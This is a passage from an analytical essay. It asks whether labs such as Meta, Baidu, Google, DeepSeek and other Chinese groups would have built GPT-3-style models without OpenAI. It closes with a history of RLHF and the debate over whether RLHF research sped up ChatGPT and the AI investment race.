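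Meta did worse when the index changed later that month. Muse Wonder had been 6 points behind Opus 5.5 on the old version. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported that it scored 44 on the new one, which put it 14 points behind Opus 5.5 and 2 behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. But users ranked it fourth in the Arena in late November. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta also released the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open and called it the most powerful open-weight model from an American company.

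Meta's change of course is some evidence against the view that money and talent were bound to produce frontier AI on the same schedule. In 2019 the company had both, along with the software, the text and a director who wanted to build intelligent machines. It lacked someone with authority who believed that a much larger language model was worth building before anyone had seen one work. LeCun rejected the rationalists' fears and also doubted that language models led to general intelligence, but these are separate opinions, and another director could easily have dismissed AI doom and been enthusiastic about large language models. Meta is only one company, and its record is better evidence of how it would have behaved than of how the whole industry would have.

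OPT came out two years after GPT-3. OpenAI had published the method, and training OPT took about two months, so Meta spent most of those two years on other research or on preparation. Without GPT-3 to copy, Meta would probably have started even later. It might then have copied Google's LaMDA, if Google had still built LaMDA by 2021 without GPT-3.

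## Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

Chinese labs started without any known help from the rationalist community, and several of them trained language models bigger than GPT-3 before Meta trained OPT. But nearly all of that work came after OpenAI had published GPT-3, so each project's value as evidence depends largely on its date. Baidu was spending heavily on large neural networks before OpenAI existed. Huawei, the server maker Inspur and a group of Beijing institutions built very large language models in the two years after GPT-3. DeepSeek started hiring only after ChatGPT had become popular.

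### Baidu and speech recognition

Baidu set up its deep learning institute early in 2013, soon after it lost the auction for Geoffrey Hinton's company. In 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, who had helped to start Google Brain, and he built up its AI laboratory in Silicon Valley. Adam Coates and Bryan Catanzaro joined him there. Catanzaro, an Nvidia researcher, had helped Ng and Coates train a large network on gaming cards at Stanford. All three already believed in bigger networks because of their own work at Stanford and Google.

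The lab's first big project was speech recognition. Older systems passed a recording through a chain of separately designed parts, such as one that identified short sounds and another that looked up which words those sounds could form. Baidu trained a neural network to do most of this work at once, so that more recordings or a bigger network could improve the whole system. Baidu's *Deep Speech* (2014) described the value of scale in deep learning as already "well-studied" and said that anyone able to train large models would also need large training sets, which were still uncommon in speech recognition.

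A year later, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) reported in *Deep Speech 2* that the same approach worked for both English and Mandarin. On several standard tests, the system did about as well as human transcribers. Training one of these models took tens of quintillions of operations, at least ten times as many as AlexNet. Techniques from supercomputing made the system seven times faster than Baidu's previous one, so experiments that had taken weeks now took days.

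Baidu is a good independent case of a company investing in scale. It had a commercial use for the work, paid for it from its own business, and published the second system in the same month that OpenAI launched.

Dario Amodei's name on the paper complicates the case a little, since he later co-founded Anthropic and had ties to effective altruism. But he spent only about a year at Baidu, and the lab had chosen its direction before he arrived. He is one of 34 authors, and comes first because the list is alphabetical. Baidu probably influenced him more than he influenced Baidu. Amodei has said that he first noticed there how reliably speech networks improved as he made them larger and gave them more data. He went on to help lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so OpenAI's confidence in scale came partly from Baidu.

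Baidu's record is weaker evidence about whether anyone else would have built GPT-3. Better speech recognition had obvious customers, so the company could justify each increase in size by the resulting drop in errors. Its researchers later measured how text prediction improves with scale, but they didn't build a giant language model.

### Chinese language models before and after GPT-3

Baidu did build smaller language models. In 2019 it published ERNIE, a variation on Google's BERT trained to fill in whole missing phrases and names. *CPT* (2021), a paper on another Chinese model, groups the country's language models by which Western design they followed: BERT, OpenAI's GPT or Google's T5. ERNIE belongs to the BERT group, so Baidu's early work on language models mainly followed Google's.

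The first large GPT-style Chinese model came out in December 2020, six months after GPT-3. In *CPM*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020) presented it as a response to two problems with GPT-3, whose training text was about 93 per cent English and whose parameters OpenAI kept private. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh as many as GPT-3. The team, from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), also trained two smaller versions. The larger of these was three times the size of the other but did little or no better on two of three text-classification tests, while the full model did clearly better than both on all three.

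Training CPM took two weeks on 64 Nvidia chips, which would cost about $65,000 at $3 per chip-hour. A university could have afforded that before GPT-3, and the chips had been on sale since 2017. Cost therefore doesn't explain why the project came only after GPT-3, which had given the researchers a reason to try.

Bigger models soon followed. The dates and sizes in the table come mostly from *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), which surveys 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022.

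| Model | Main developers | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | Tsinghua, BAAI | December 2020 | 6 | 2.6 billion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, Peng Cheng Lab | April 2021 | 11 | 207 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | BAAI | June 2021 | 12 | 1.75 trillion, mostly idle for any one word |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 16 | 245 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | December 2021 | 19 | 260 billion |
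| GLM-130B | Tsinghua, Zhipu | August 2022 | 26 | 130 billion |

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that OpenAI's GPT-3 and their own early experiments had inspired their choice of design. They called GPT-3 "revolutionary" for practical uses because a company no longer had to label many examples and retrain a model for every new task. That is an ordinary commercial reason to want a very large general-purpose model, but it was much harder to see before OpenAI had built one.

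Huawei trained PanGu-α on 2,048 of its own Ascend chips, so by 2021 at least one Chinese company didn't need Nvidia's. The model matched GPT-3 in size but not in training. According to Ding and Xiao, the team stopped after 40 billion word fragments, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. The schedule in the PanGu-α paper comes to about 400 billion, so Huawei probably meant to train for much longer. On the same test, the full model's loss was only about 7 per cent lower than that of a version with one-eightieth as many parameters. Under OpenAI's scaling law, the gap would be about 28 per cent for models with enough data and training. The PanGu-α team described its models as still under-trained.

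Inspur came closer with Yuan 1.0, which Ding and Xiao report used about 12 per cent more computation than GPT-3, a comparison made by Inspur's own researchers. Ding and Xiao write that Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about the same amount as GPT-3, although the figure in their table is less than a seventh as large. So at least one Chinese company matched GPT-3's training computation within a year and a half.

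GPT-3 changed Baidu's plans, even though the company already had its own language models. In July 2021, Baidu was working with a model of 10 billion parameters (*ERNIE 3.0*, 2021). Five months later it had Titan, which was 26 times larger. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that GPT-3 had shown that scaling up language models "can further exploit their enormous potential". They also kept their own ideas, such as training the model on a database of facts as well as ordinary text.

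Titan was too expensive to run for many practical uses, so Baidu used it to train several smaller models while Titan itself was still training. This did not require a belief in AGI, and Google or Baidu might have tried something similar without OpenAI. But Baidu had measured the scaling law four years earlier and did not build a model this large until after GPT-3 came out.

### Beijing's own AGI project

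BAAI is better evidence that people outside the rationalist community would have pursued AGI. China's science ministry and Beijing's city government backed its creation as a non-profit in November 2018, a year and a half before GPT-3. According to Ding and Xiao, it appears to be China's most ambitious effort aimed explicitly at AGI. It brought together researchers from leading universities and executives from companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi, and could give projects both grants and computing power.

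Its best-known release, Wu Dao 2.0, was less impressive than the headlines suggested. Ding and Xiao explain that it was a series of separate models, though reporters described a single model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 that could do everything from writing to predicting how proteins fold. They also note that no paper clearly describes the model with 1.75 trillion parameters. That model was a mixture of experts, the design Google had used for its 137-billion-parameter network in 2017. It had 480 experts, so each had fewer than 4 billion parameters on average. If each word used only one or two experts, the model needed far less computation per word than GPT-3.

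National rivalry gave BAAI a motive American labs mostly lacked. OpenAI didn't offer GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could amount to a "technological blockade". He compared training large models to an arms race and said the academy had a duty to release its own. A government with this attitude will pay to match a foreign model whatever its makers believe. It has less reason to pay for an unproven kind of model that no rival has, so this motive is stronger evidence that China would follow than that it would go first.

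Even after GPT-3, funding for large language models could be hard to find. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu et al., 2022) describes a project that Tsinghua researchers conceived in December 2021, and calls GPT-3 "the pioneer for this effort". No organisation was willing to sponsor so large a project and give the model away. The team borrowed time on several kinds of Chinese and foreign chips until the start-up Zhipu provided 768 Nvidia A100s in April 2022.

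The team had also badly underestimated the technical difficulty. More than 30 preliminary runs failed, and the team found little public information about how others had trained models of this size. The successful run took two months and about as much computation as GPT-3's. GLM-130B scored about one percentage point higher than GPT-3 on the broad exam that Meta later used to test LLaMA. The researchers also shrank it enough to run on four gaming graphics cards.

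So a capable group that knew the approach worked still needed seven months and many failed attempts to repeat it. Without GPT-3, the same failures could easily have persuaded the team, or its sponsor, that models of this size weren't worth the effort.

Chinese labs also changed course in response to research from abroad. Ding and Xiao report that the race for more parameters eased after DeepMind showed in 2022 that extra training text could matter as much as extra size. The GLM-130B team cited that result as its reason for training on as much text as it could in its 60 days with the chips. Labs pursuing giant models for their own reasons might have noticed the need for more text themselves, since Baidu had already studied how data and model size should grow together, but these labs took both the original direction and the correction from OpenAI and DeepMind.

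### Liang Wenfeng's two interviews

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and was convinced by 2008 that it would change the world. He made his money through High-Flyer, a fund he founded in 2015 that traded using computer models and managed about 100 billion yuan by 2021. In May 2023 the journalist 于丽丽 (Yu Lili, 2023) published Liang's first public interview in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which both sides of the argument can cite.

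Liang said that ChatGPT was the great shock for outsiders, but that for insiders a new era had begun with AlexNet in 2012. High-Flyer started with one graphics card and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. That year it built Firefly I, a computer with 1,100 cards, for about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed in 2021, with about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, and cost 1 billion yuan. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the purchase to buying a piano for a family that can afford one and has people eager to play it.

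People who think frontier AI was coming anyway can point to nearly all of this. Liang had no known contact with rationalists, yet he wanted to build AGI and had the money to try. By 2019, before GPT-3, he owned more computing power than most university departments. One objection to the argument from commercial demand is that frontier AI needed backers who cared about something other than profit. Liang told Yu that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for DeepSeek's research, and that OpenAI's early investors hadn't been thinking about returns either. Even if such backers were necessary, Liang is evidence that curiosity, and not only worry about superintelligence, could motivate them.

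In the same interview he described how much OpenAI had influenced him. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, he said, "the direction was clear that a lot of compute was needed", and the tenfold increase in his cards came the following year. DeepSeek began hiring at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. Its plan included replicating GPT-4 while studying how it worked. He expected both large companies and start-ups to have their own language models by 2024 at the latest, because OpenAI was leading the way and the necessary papers and code were public.

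For more than a year between buying the chips and hiring the team, High-Flyer had the money, the machine and a founder fascinated by AI, but there is no sign that it trained a model like GPT-3. Its machine, Firefly II, could have done the computing for OPT, Meta's copy of GPT-3, in less than four days with all its chips busy. Liang seems to have needed the example of GPT-3 to buy the chips, and that of ChatGPT to hire people to train large language models on them.

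His account of his motives deserves some caution. He was recruiting in May 2023, when it helped to seem farsighted, and his trading fund could have bought computers for business reasons he preferred not to discuss. The purchases themselves are less doubtful, since High-Flyer did own many chips before most Chinese companies wanted them.

A second interview, from July 2024, appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. By then the company had released DeepSeek-V2, which cost users about a seventieth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Part of the saving came from a new form of attention. As a transformer generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all the earlier words in memory. DeepSeek compressed them, which cut the memory needed to 5–13 per cent of the usual amount. A young researcher had the idea, and a team spent months making it work. Nobody on the V2 team had come back from a job overseas.

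This invention makes it more plausible that a Chinese group could have come up with other parts of the technology, including something like the transformer, if nobody else had. However, Liang himself told the interviewer that while people often put China one or two years behind the United States, "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation." He thought Chinese companies had treated the scaling law as something that simply arrived, even though Western-led communities had spent generations creating it. In his view, companies lacked confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people for original work, rather than money.

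If Liang was right about his competitors, most of them would have been slow to build a giant language model until an American company had shown it was useful. DeepSeek might have been an exception. According to Yu, Liang also said it was partly a historical accident that ChatGPT came from OpenAI, which suggests he thought another lab could have produced it, though he didn't say which lab or when.

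DeepSeek also bears on whether labs would have had the same character without the rationalists. ChinaTalk notes that DeepSeek's mission statement describes exploring the mystery of AGI with curiosity, with no mention of safety or what is at stake for humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic both made safety part of their stated purpose from the beginning. A mission statement is a poor guide to what a company does, but this one shows that a founder can aim for AGI without adopting the rationalists' concerns.

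### What a short lag can prove

Chinese labs remain fairly close behind American ones in 2026, though how close depends on the test. Moonshot's best model was 12 points behind the American leader on Artificial Analysis's October index, and the gap looked smaller in the Arena. Neither result measures the lag in months.

Earlier lags are easier to date. Huawei passed GPT-3's parameter count 11 months after GPT-3's release, and the GLM-130B team reported better results than GPT-3's after a little over two years. Chinese chatbots, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, first opened to the general public in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* attributes that late start to heavy state regulation, so the companies may have been ready sooner.

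It is tempting to conclude that China would have had frontier AI a year or two later even if OpenAI had never existed. That doesn't follow. Suppose a lab would have built a certain model by itself at date *D*. A rival publishes a similar model at date *P*, and copying it takes *c* years. The lab's model then appears at whichever date comes first,

min(*D*, *P* + *c*).

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and Huawei released PanGu-α eleven months later, in April 2021. That release date would be the same whether Huawei, without GPT-3, would have built such a model in 2022 or in 2030. The lag measures how quickly a method spreads once somebody has shown that it works, but the counterfactual depends on when Huawei would have built one on its own.

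The Chinese models are little help in estimating *D*. The earliest in Ding and Xiao's survey is CPM, from December 2020. By then every large Chinese lab could read OpenAI's paper, so none had to find out for itself whether a giant language model was worth building.

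## Whether another lab would have built GPT-3

Before GPT-3, Google seemed the company most likely to test whether a giant language model was worth building. It had invented the transformer in 2017, it made its own AI chips, and its daily revenue was several times the likely cost of developing GPT-3. OpenAI had a small fraction of Google's money and staff, yet it built GPT-3 before Google built anything similar. Anyone who thinks frontier AI would have come just as soon without the rationalists has to explain why Google wasn't first.

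### From product reviews to GPT-3

The GPT series grew out of an experiment by Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI. In April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever described a recurrent network that they had trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although nobody had labelled the reviews. To predict the text well, the network had learned something about its meaning. Jozefowicz had previously led Google's 2016 study of large word-prediction networks.

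In June 2018 Radford's team switched to the text-generating half of Google's transformer. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. The team then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, and it beat the best previous results on 9 of 12 tests. GPT-2 followed in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The team skipped the extra training and wrote the task into the prompt instead. GPT-2 produced surprisingly fluent paragraphs but was bad at most tasks, answering only 4 per cent of the questions in a set taken from Google searches.

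Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented GPT-3 as a test of whether a larger model would be better at working out a task from its prompt. Transformers had grown from about 100 million parameters to 17 billion in two years, and each increase had brought improvements. Working out a task takes many skills, so they thought it plausible that this ability would improve too. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and made the model more than a hundred times larger.

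A prompt for GPT-3 could include 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word. The model had to continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. On one set of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with more. The last score beat those of all models that had been trained specially for the test and, like GPT-3, could not look up answers. GPT-3 was still poor at some kinds of reading comprehension.

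Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, and larger models tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt. A rival that stopped at 13 billion parameters would have seen less reason to continue.

### Where OpenAI's belief in scale came from

Sutskever had believed in large networks since before OpenAI existed. He had helped build AlexNet, and in 2014, while at Google, he told a conference that a very big network trained on a very big dataset was guaranteed to succeed. He later said that the ideas behind deep learning had been around for years, but people had lacked data, computing power and "conviction". His own conviction seems to have wavered, since he told Musk in 2016 that the missing ingredient was powerful new ideas, but Radford's results may have helped restore it.

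At Baidu, Dario Amodei had seen speech networks improve with size. Radford has no known ties to the rationalists and drew his evidence from his own experiments. So none of the three men needed the community to tell them that larger networks would work better. Rationalists weren't especially attached to that belief either. Yudkowsky's institute worked mainly on mathematical theories of ideal agents, and within days of GPT-3's publication a LessWrong post called it "a disappointing paper".

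The community can more plausibly take credit for some of the motives behind GPT-3. Amodei has said that he wanted larger language models partly for safety research, because small ones weren't capable enough to learn much from human feedback. Six of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors, including the first two listed, later co-founded Anthropic, so several of the people who did the work cared a great deal about AI risk.

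### Gwern's explanation

In his essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, tries to explain why the other labs hadn't built GPT-3. He describes a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, such as the transformer, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour by training larger networks on enough varied data. He thought that Sutskever, Amodei and others at OpenAI believed this and that their main rivals didn't.

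In his view, Google Brain was too practical. It built enormous mixture-of-experts models mostly because it hoped to use something like them in Google Translate. DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which AGI would need many separate algorithms, like the parts of a mammal's brain, and researchers would have to invent each one before scaling it up. It could also take its time because Google funded it. Facebook's lab wasn't interested. OpenAI had no hope of beating DeepMind by using DeepMind's methods, so it had little to lose by trying an unpopular idea.

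Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at roughly $5 million, which any of these companies could have paid. He concluded that they lacked "the courage of their convictions". As evidence he noted that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after the GPT-3 paper, no other lab had published a dense model with more than 17 billion parameters. (A dense model uses all its parameters for every word, unlike a mixture of experts.)

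But Gwern was judging from outside, largely from papers and Twitter posts, and labs can be far ahead of what they publish. DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, within weeks of his count, and announced it a year later in *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021). At Google, Noam Shazeer had been arguing for a far larger version of the chatbot Meena before GPT-3 came out.

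The gap may also have a less philosophical explanation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are we in an AI overhang* wondered whether labs have to train a model with 100 billion parameters before they can learn to train one with a trillion. The many failed runs behind GLM-130B suggest that the engineering was hard. Still, OpenAI jumped from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters, and Google had more experience with large networks than anyone.

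Gwern doubted in 2020 that many organisations would change their research philosophy because of GPT-3. Two years later, his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that DeepMind and Google Brain were making scale a priority. Either they had never been as sceptical as he thought, or GPT-3 changed their minds quickly. They would probably have built something like GPT-3 fairly soon by themselves if they were already close to believing in scale, but could have taken much longer if it took GPT-3 to persuade them.

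### Extending the trend

Another way to estimate the wait is to extrapolate the growth in model size before GPT-3. The table lists the main dense language models from BERT onwards and when their developers announced them. Most of the sizes come from Rae and colleagues. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, also belongs between GPT-3 and HyperCLOVA.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Connection with OpenAI's work |
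|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 billion | Smaller version matched GPT-1 in size |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | OpenAI's own |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Design followed GPT-2 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | No close one |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Used Nvidia's Megatron methods |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | OpenAI's own |
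| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 billion | Korean counterpart to GPT-3 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 billion | Close to GPT-3 in design and size |
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft, Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | Successor to the two companies' earlier models |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | Design adapted from GPT-2 |

Suppose that the size of the largest model grows by a constant percentage each month. If it goes from *N*₁ to *N*₂ billion parameters in Δ months, the further wait for a model with 175 billion is

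wait = Δ · ln(175 / *N*₂) / ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁).

Model size grew 50-fold in the 16 months from BERT to Turing-NLG. At that pace, another lab would have reached GPT-3's size 9.5 months after Turing-NLG, in late November 2020, about six months after OpenAI. But most of that growth came early. Size only doubled in the six months from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG. At that slower pace, it would have taken another lab 19.5 months, until September 2021, about 16 months after GPT-3. Nvidia published its paper on Megatron-LM a month after announcing the model, and counting from the paper implies faster growth, which shortens the gap with GPT-3 to about 13 months.

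A more serious flaw is that OpenAI had already influenced this trend. GPT-2 is one of the points on it, Nvidia modelled Megatron-LM on GPT-2, and Microsoft used Nvidia's methods to train Turing-NLG. Without OpenAI, Nvidia might have built a giant version of BERT instead, or demonstrated its chips on something else.

Removing these models leaves only Google's BERT and T5, which give an even earlier date. Google's largest model grew 32-fold in a year, and at that pace Google would have reached 175 billion parameters in August 2020. But the next big language model it published, Meena, was smaller than T5, and Google didn't pass 175 billion until PaLM in April 2022. That was 20 months later than the trend implied, even though Google knew from GPT-3 what to expect.

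Some evidence suggests that models would have kept growing without GPT-2. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an introduction to the field, credits BERT's success with setting off a "gold rush" in ever larger language models. But BERT and many of the models that copied it were built to interpret text. Larger versions would have improved search results without showing that a model could learn a new task from its prompt.

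The rivals were also increasing model size in small steps. T5 was about a third larger than Megatron-LM, and Turing-NLG was about half as large again as T5, while GPT-3 was ten times the size of Turing-NLG. A lab that scales up gradually can stop whenever the results of a step are disappointing. Gwern admits that, after looking at Meena, T5, Turing-NLG and others, he thought the gains from size were starting to shrink. He expected that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further, even though he was more sympathetic to scaling than most people.

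Microsoft's progress better supports the view that another lab would have built GPT-3. In June 2019 Kevin Scott complained that the company had taken six months to train a model with 340 million parameters. Eight months later it announced one 50 times that size. Microsoft could improve fast once its executives cared, but by then it had also agreed to fund OpenAI, and it provided the computers for GPT-3. It was therefore paying for both its own models and OpenAI's, and it left the next tenfold increase in size to OpenAI.

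### Cottier's study of how GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier made the most careful attempt to measure GPT-3's effect on other labs in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He spent about 500 hours on the project in 2022 while working for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. He did case studies of nine models and consulted about 30 people, some 17 of whom had experience developing large language models. He counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, predicted text and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of what GPT-3 needed.

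In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), he estimated how much earlier GPT-3 came than experts would have expected. He used three methods:

- The average trend in training computation reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, 25 months after the paper.
- The largest models are often about ten times above the average trend. A model that far above it would have matched GPT-3 in July 2020, two months after the paper.
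- A researcher who had trained large language models told him that GPT-3 probably pushed other labs towards them about a year early.

Cottier gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months.

He rounded this to 11 months, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17, and noted that the range should probably be wider. The first two estimates in the average differ by almost two years. The second method treats GPT-3 as a fairly normal record-breaking model, which is close to assuming that OpenAI made little difference.

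Cottier also guessed that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers on GPT-3 and the scaling law, another lab would have discovered one or the other within about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. He gave the same figures for how much knowing about GPT-3 sped up the development of language models at DeepMind and Google. Rethink Priorities says that many of the main conclusions rest more on arguments and intuitions than on hard data.

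These estimates are too short for a world without OpenAI. Cottier imagined OpenAI keeping two discoveries to itself in 2020. By then, GPT-2 was public, anyone could download Nvidia's Megatron code, and former OpenAI employees were working for its competitors. If OpenAI had never existed, other labs would have lacked most of that help.

DeepMind's language model Gopher is poor evidence of what would have happened without the rationalists. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models for alignment research soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later added "an organizational push". So DeepMind started on large language models before the GPT-3 paper, which counts against Gwern's account of the lab. But the project had a safety motive, it began around the time Irving arrived from OpenAI, and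 DeepMind itself had rationalist ties. Gopher also drew on OpenAI's work. Rae and colleagues took its design from GPT-2 with two changes, and wrote that GPT-3 had achieved in practice the gains that earlier studies predicted.

DeepMind was also further behind OpenAI than the seven months given in Cottier's summary. That figure runs from the publication of GPT-3's paper to the end of training for DeepMind's Gopher. OpenAI had held the paper back, and Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019. If he is right, DeepMind was about 14 months behind.

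Most organisations that wanted a model like GPT-3 had trouble getting enough computing power and then enough skilled engineers. Cottier found that Google and DeepMind had plenty of both. He thinks that before GPT-3 they didn't realise how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. Baidu had already published evidence that the gains were predictable, so the usefulness was probably harder to see. Even the GPT-3 paper didn't make that usefulness obvious to everyone. Interest rose sharply only when people with access to the model began posting examples of what it could do. If Google had built a similar model first and kept it private, as it did with LaMDA, far fewer people would have noticed.

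Falling costs limit how long the delay could have lasted. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's copy two years later, a drop due mostly to better chips. All the computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failures, may have cost $49 million. Some of the later saving came from methods published after GPT-3, but each new generation of chips would still have made the experiment easier to approve. If OpenAI had never existed, a delay of one to three years seems reasonable for a model of GPT-3's ability. Shazeer's enthusiasm at Google supports the lower end of that range, while Google's slowness to build such a model even after seeing GPT-3 supports the upper end.

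### Altman's email of October 2022

On 1 October 2022 Sam Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI, a London start-up, had released the image generator Stable Diffusion that August. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit, and the programmer Simon Willison reproduced part of it on his blog.

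Altman was right to expect competition. Less than five months later, Meta published LLaMA-13B, which was much like the model he had in mind. But both Meta and Stability had had more than two years to learn from GPT-3. The email is good evidence that OpenAI's lead was disappearing by 2022, but it hardly supports the idea that someone else would have built a model like GPT-3 first in 2020.

Altman also thought releasing such a model would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". OpenAI didn't release one at the time, but it had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, which could have had a similar effect. An investor has little reason to pay a new team to find out whether a giant language model is useful when customers can already rent one. Some groups that would have built their own version of GPT-3 may never have started, or may have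 started later as imitators.

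## Human feedback training, ChatGPT and the investment that followed

GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued the text it received instead of answering it. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. People who worried about AI risk developed a remedy, training models with human feedback, and OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, which led the largest technology companies to compete over chatbots. If safety research removed the last obstacle to selling language models, the rationalist network sped up AI in a way that has little to do with who founded the AI companies.

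### Training a model on people's preferences

The remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards for good results instead of being shown the right answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to thousands of prompts. The team trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model had given to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which a person has judged one answer better than the other.

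The team used these pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. If answer A scores *r*(A) and answer B scores *r*(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If A leads by 2 points, it should win 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

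Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read them. A model that chased the score alone would drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate, so the team subtracted a penalty for drifting. Leaving aside a term that preserves the model's general skill at predicting text, training maximises the average of

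*r* − *β* · ln(*p*(new) / *p*(old)),

where *p*(new) is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, *p*(old) is the probability that the imitation-trained version gave it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was much better at doing what people asked, although it contained no more knowledge. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85 per cent of comparisons, or 71 per cent if GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT's human feedback training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

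### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI's work on the method began with simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. People had to judge less than 1 per cent of what the system did, because the reward model scored the rest.

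The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and included Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Its motive was largely safety. The paper connects the difficulty of writing down a goal with Nick Bostrom's warnings about machines that pursue the wrong one. But the basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same approach as 2012 and 2014 work by Riad Akrour's group, which had tried it on much simpler tasks, and they cite many other attempts to learn from human ratings. Their main contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks.

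Paul Christiano described the later history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He tried the method on a language model in 2017 with Alec Radford's help, but the recurrent network they used wasn't promising enough. Geoffrey Irving built a larger team in 2018 and finished a first version the next year. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's team improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, before colleagues on its alignment team finished InstructGPT.

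Christiano is part of the rationalist network only in the wide sense. He often disagrees with Yudkowsky and wrote in the same discussion that he disagrees with the rationalists' evaluations of nearly everything.

### Habryka's charge and Christiano's reply

Oliver Habryka had been arguing for about two years that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. When Christiano defended the research in January 2023, Habryka replied in the comments that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research. He added that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other lab focused on building more capable AI that had set up RLHF since GPT-3.

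Christiano thought imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it as an assistant for ordinary users, made it easy to try, and released it before the public had noticed how good language models had become. The underlying model had also improved greatly since GPT-3. People would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also believed that John Schulman, whose team he credited with building ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's help.

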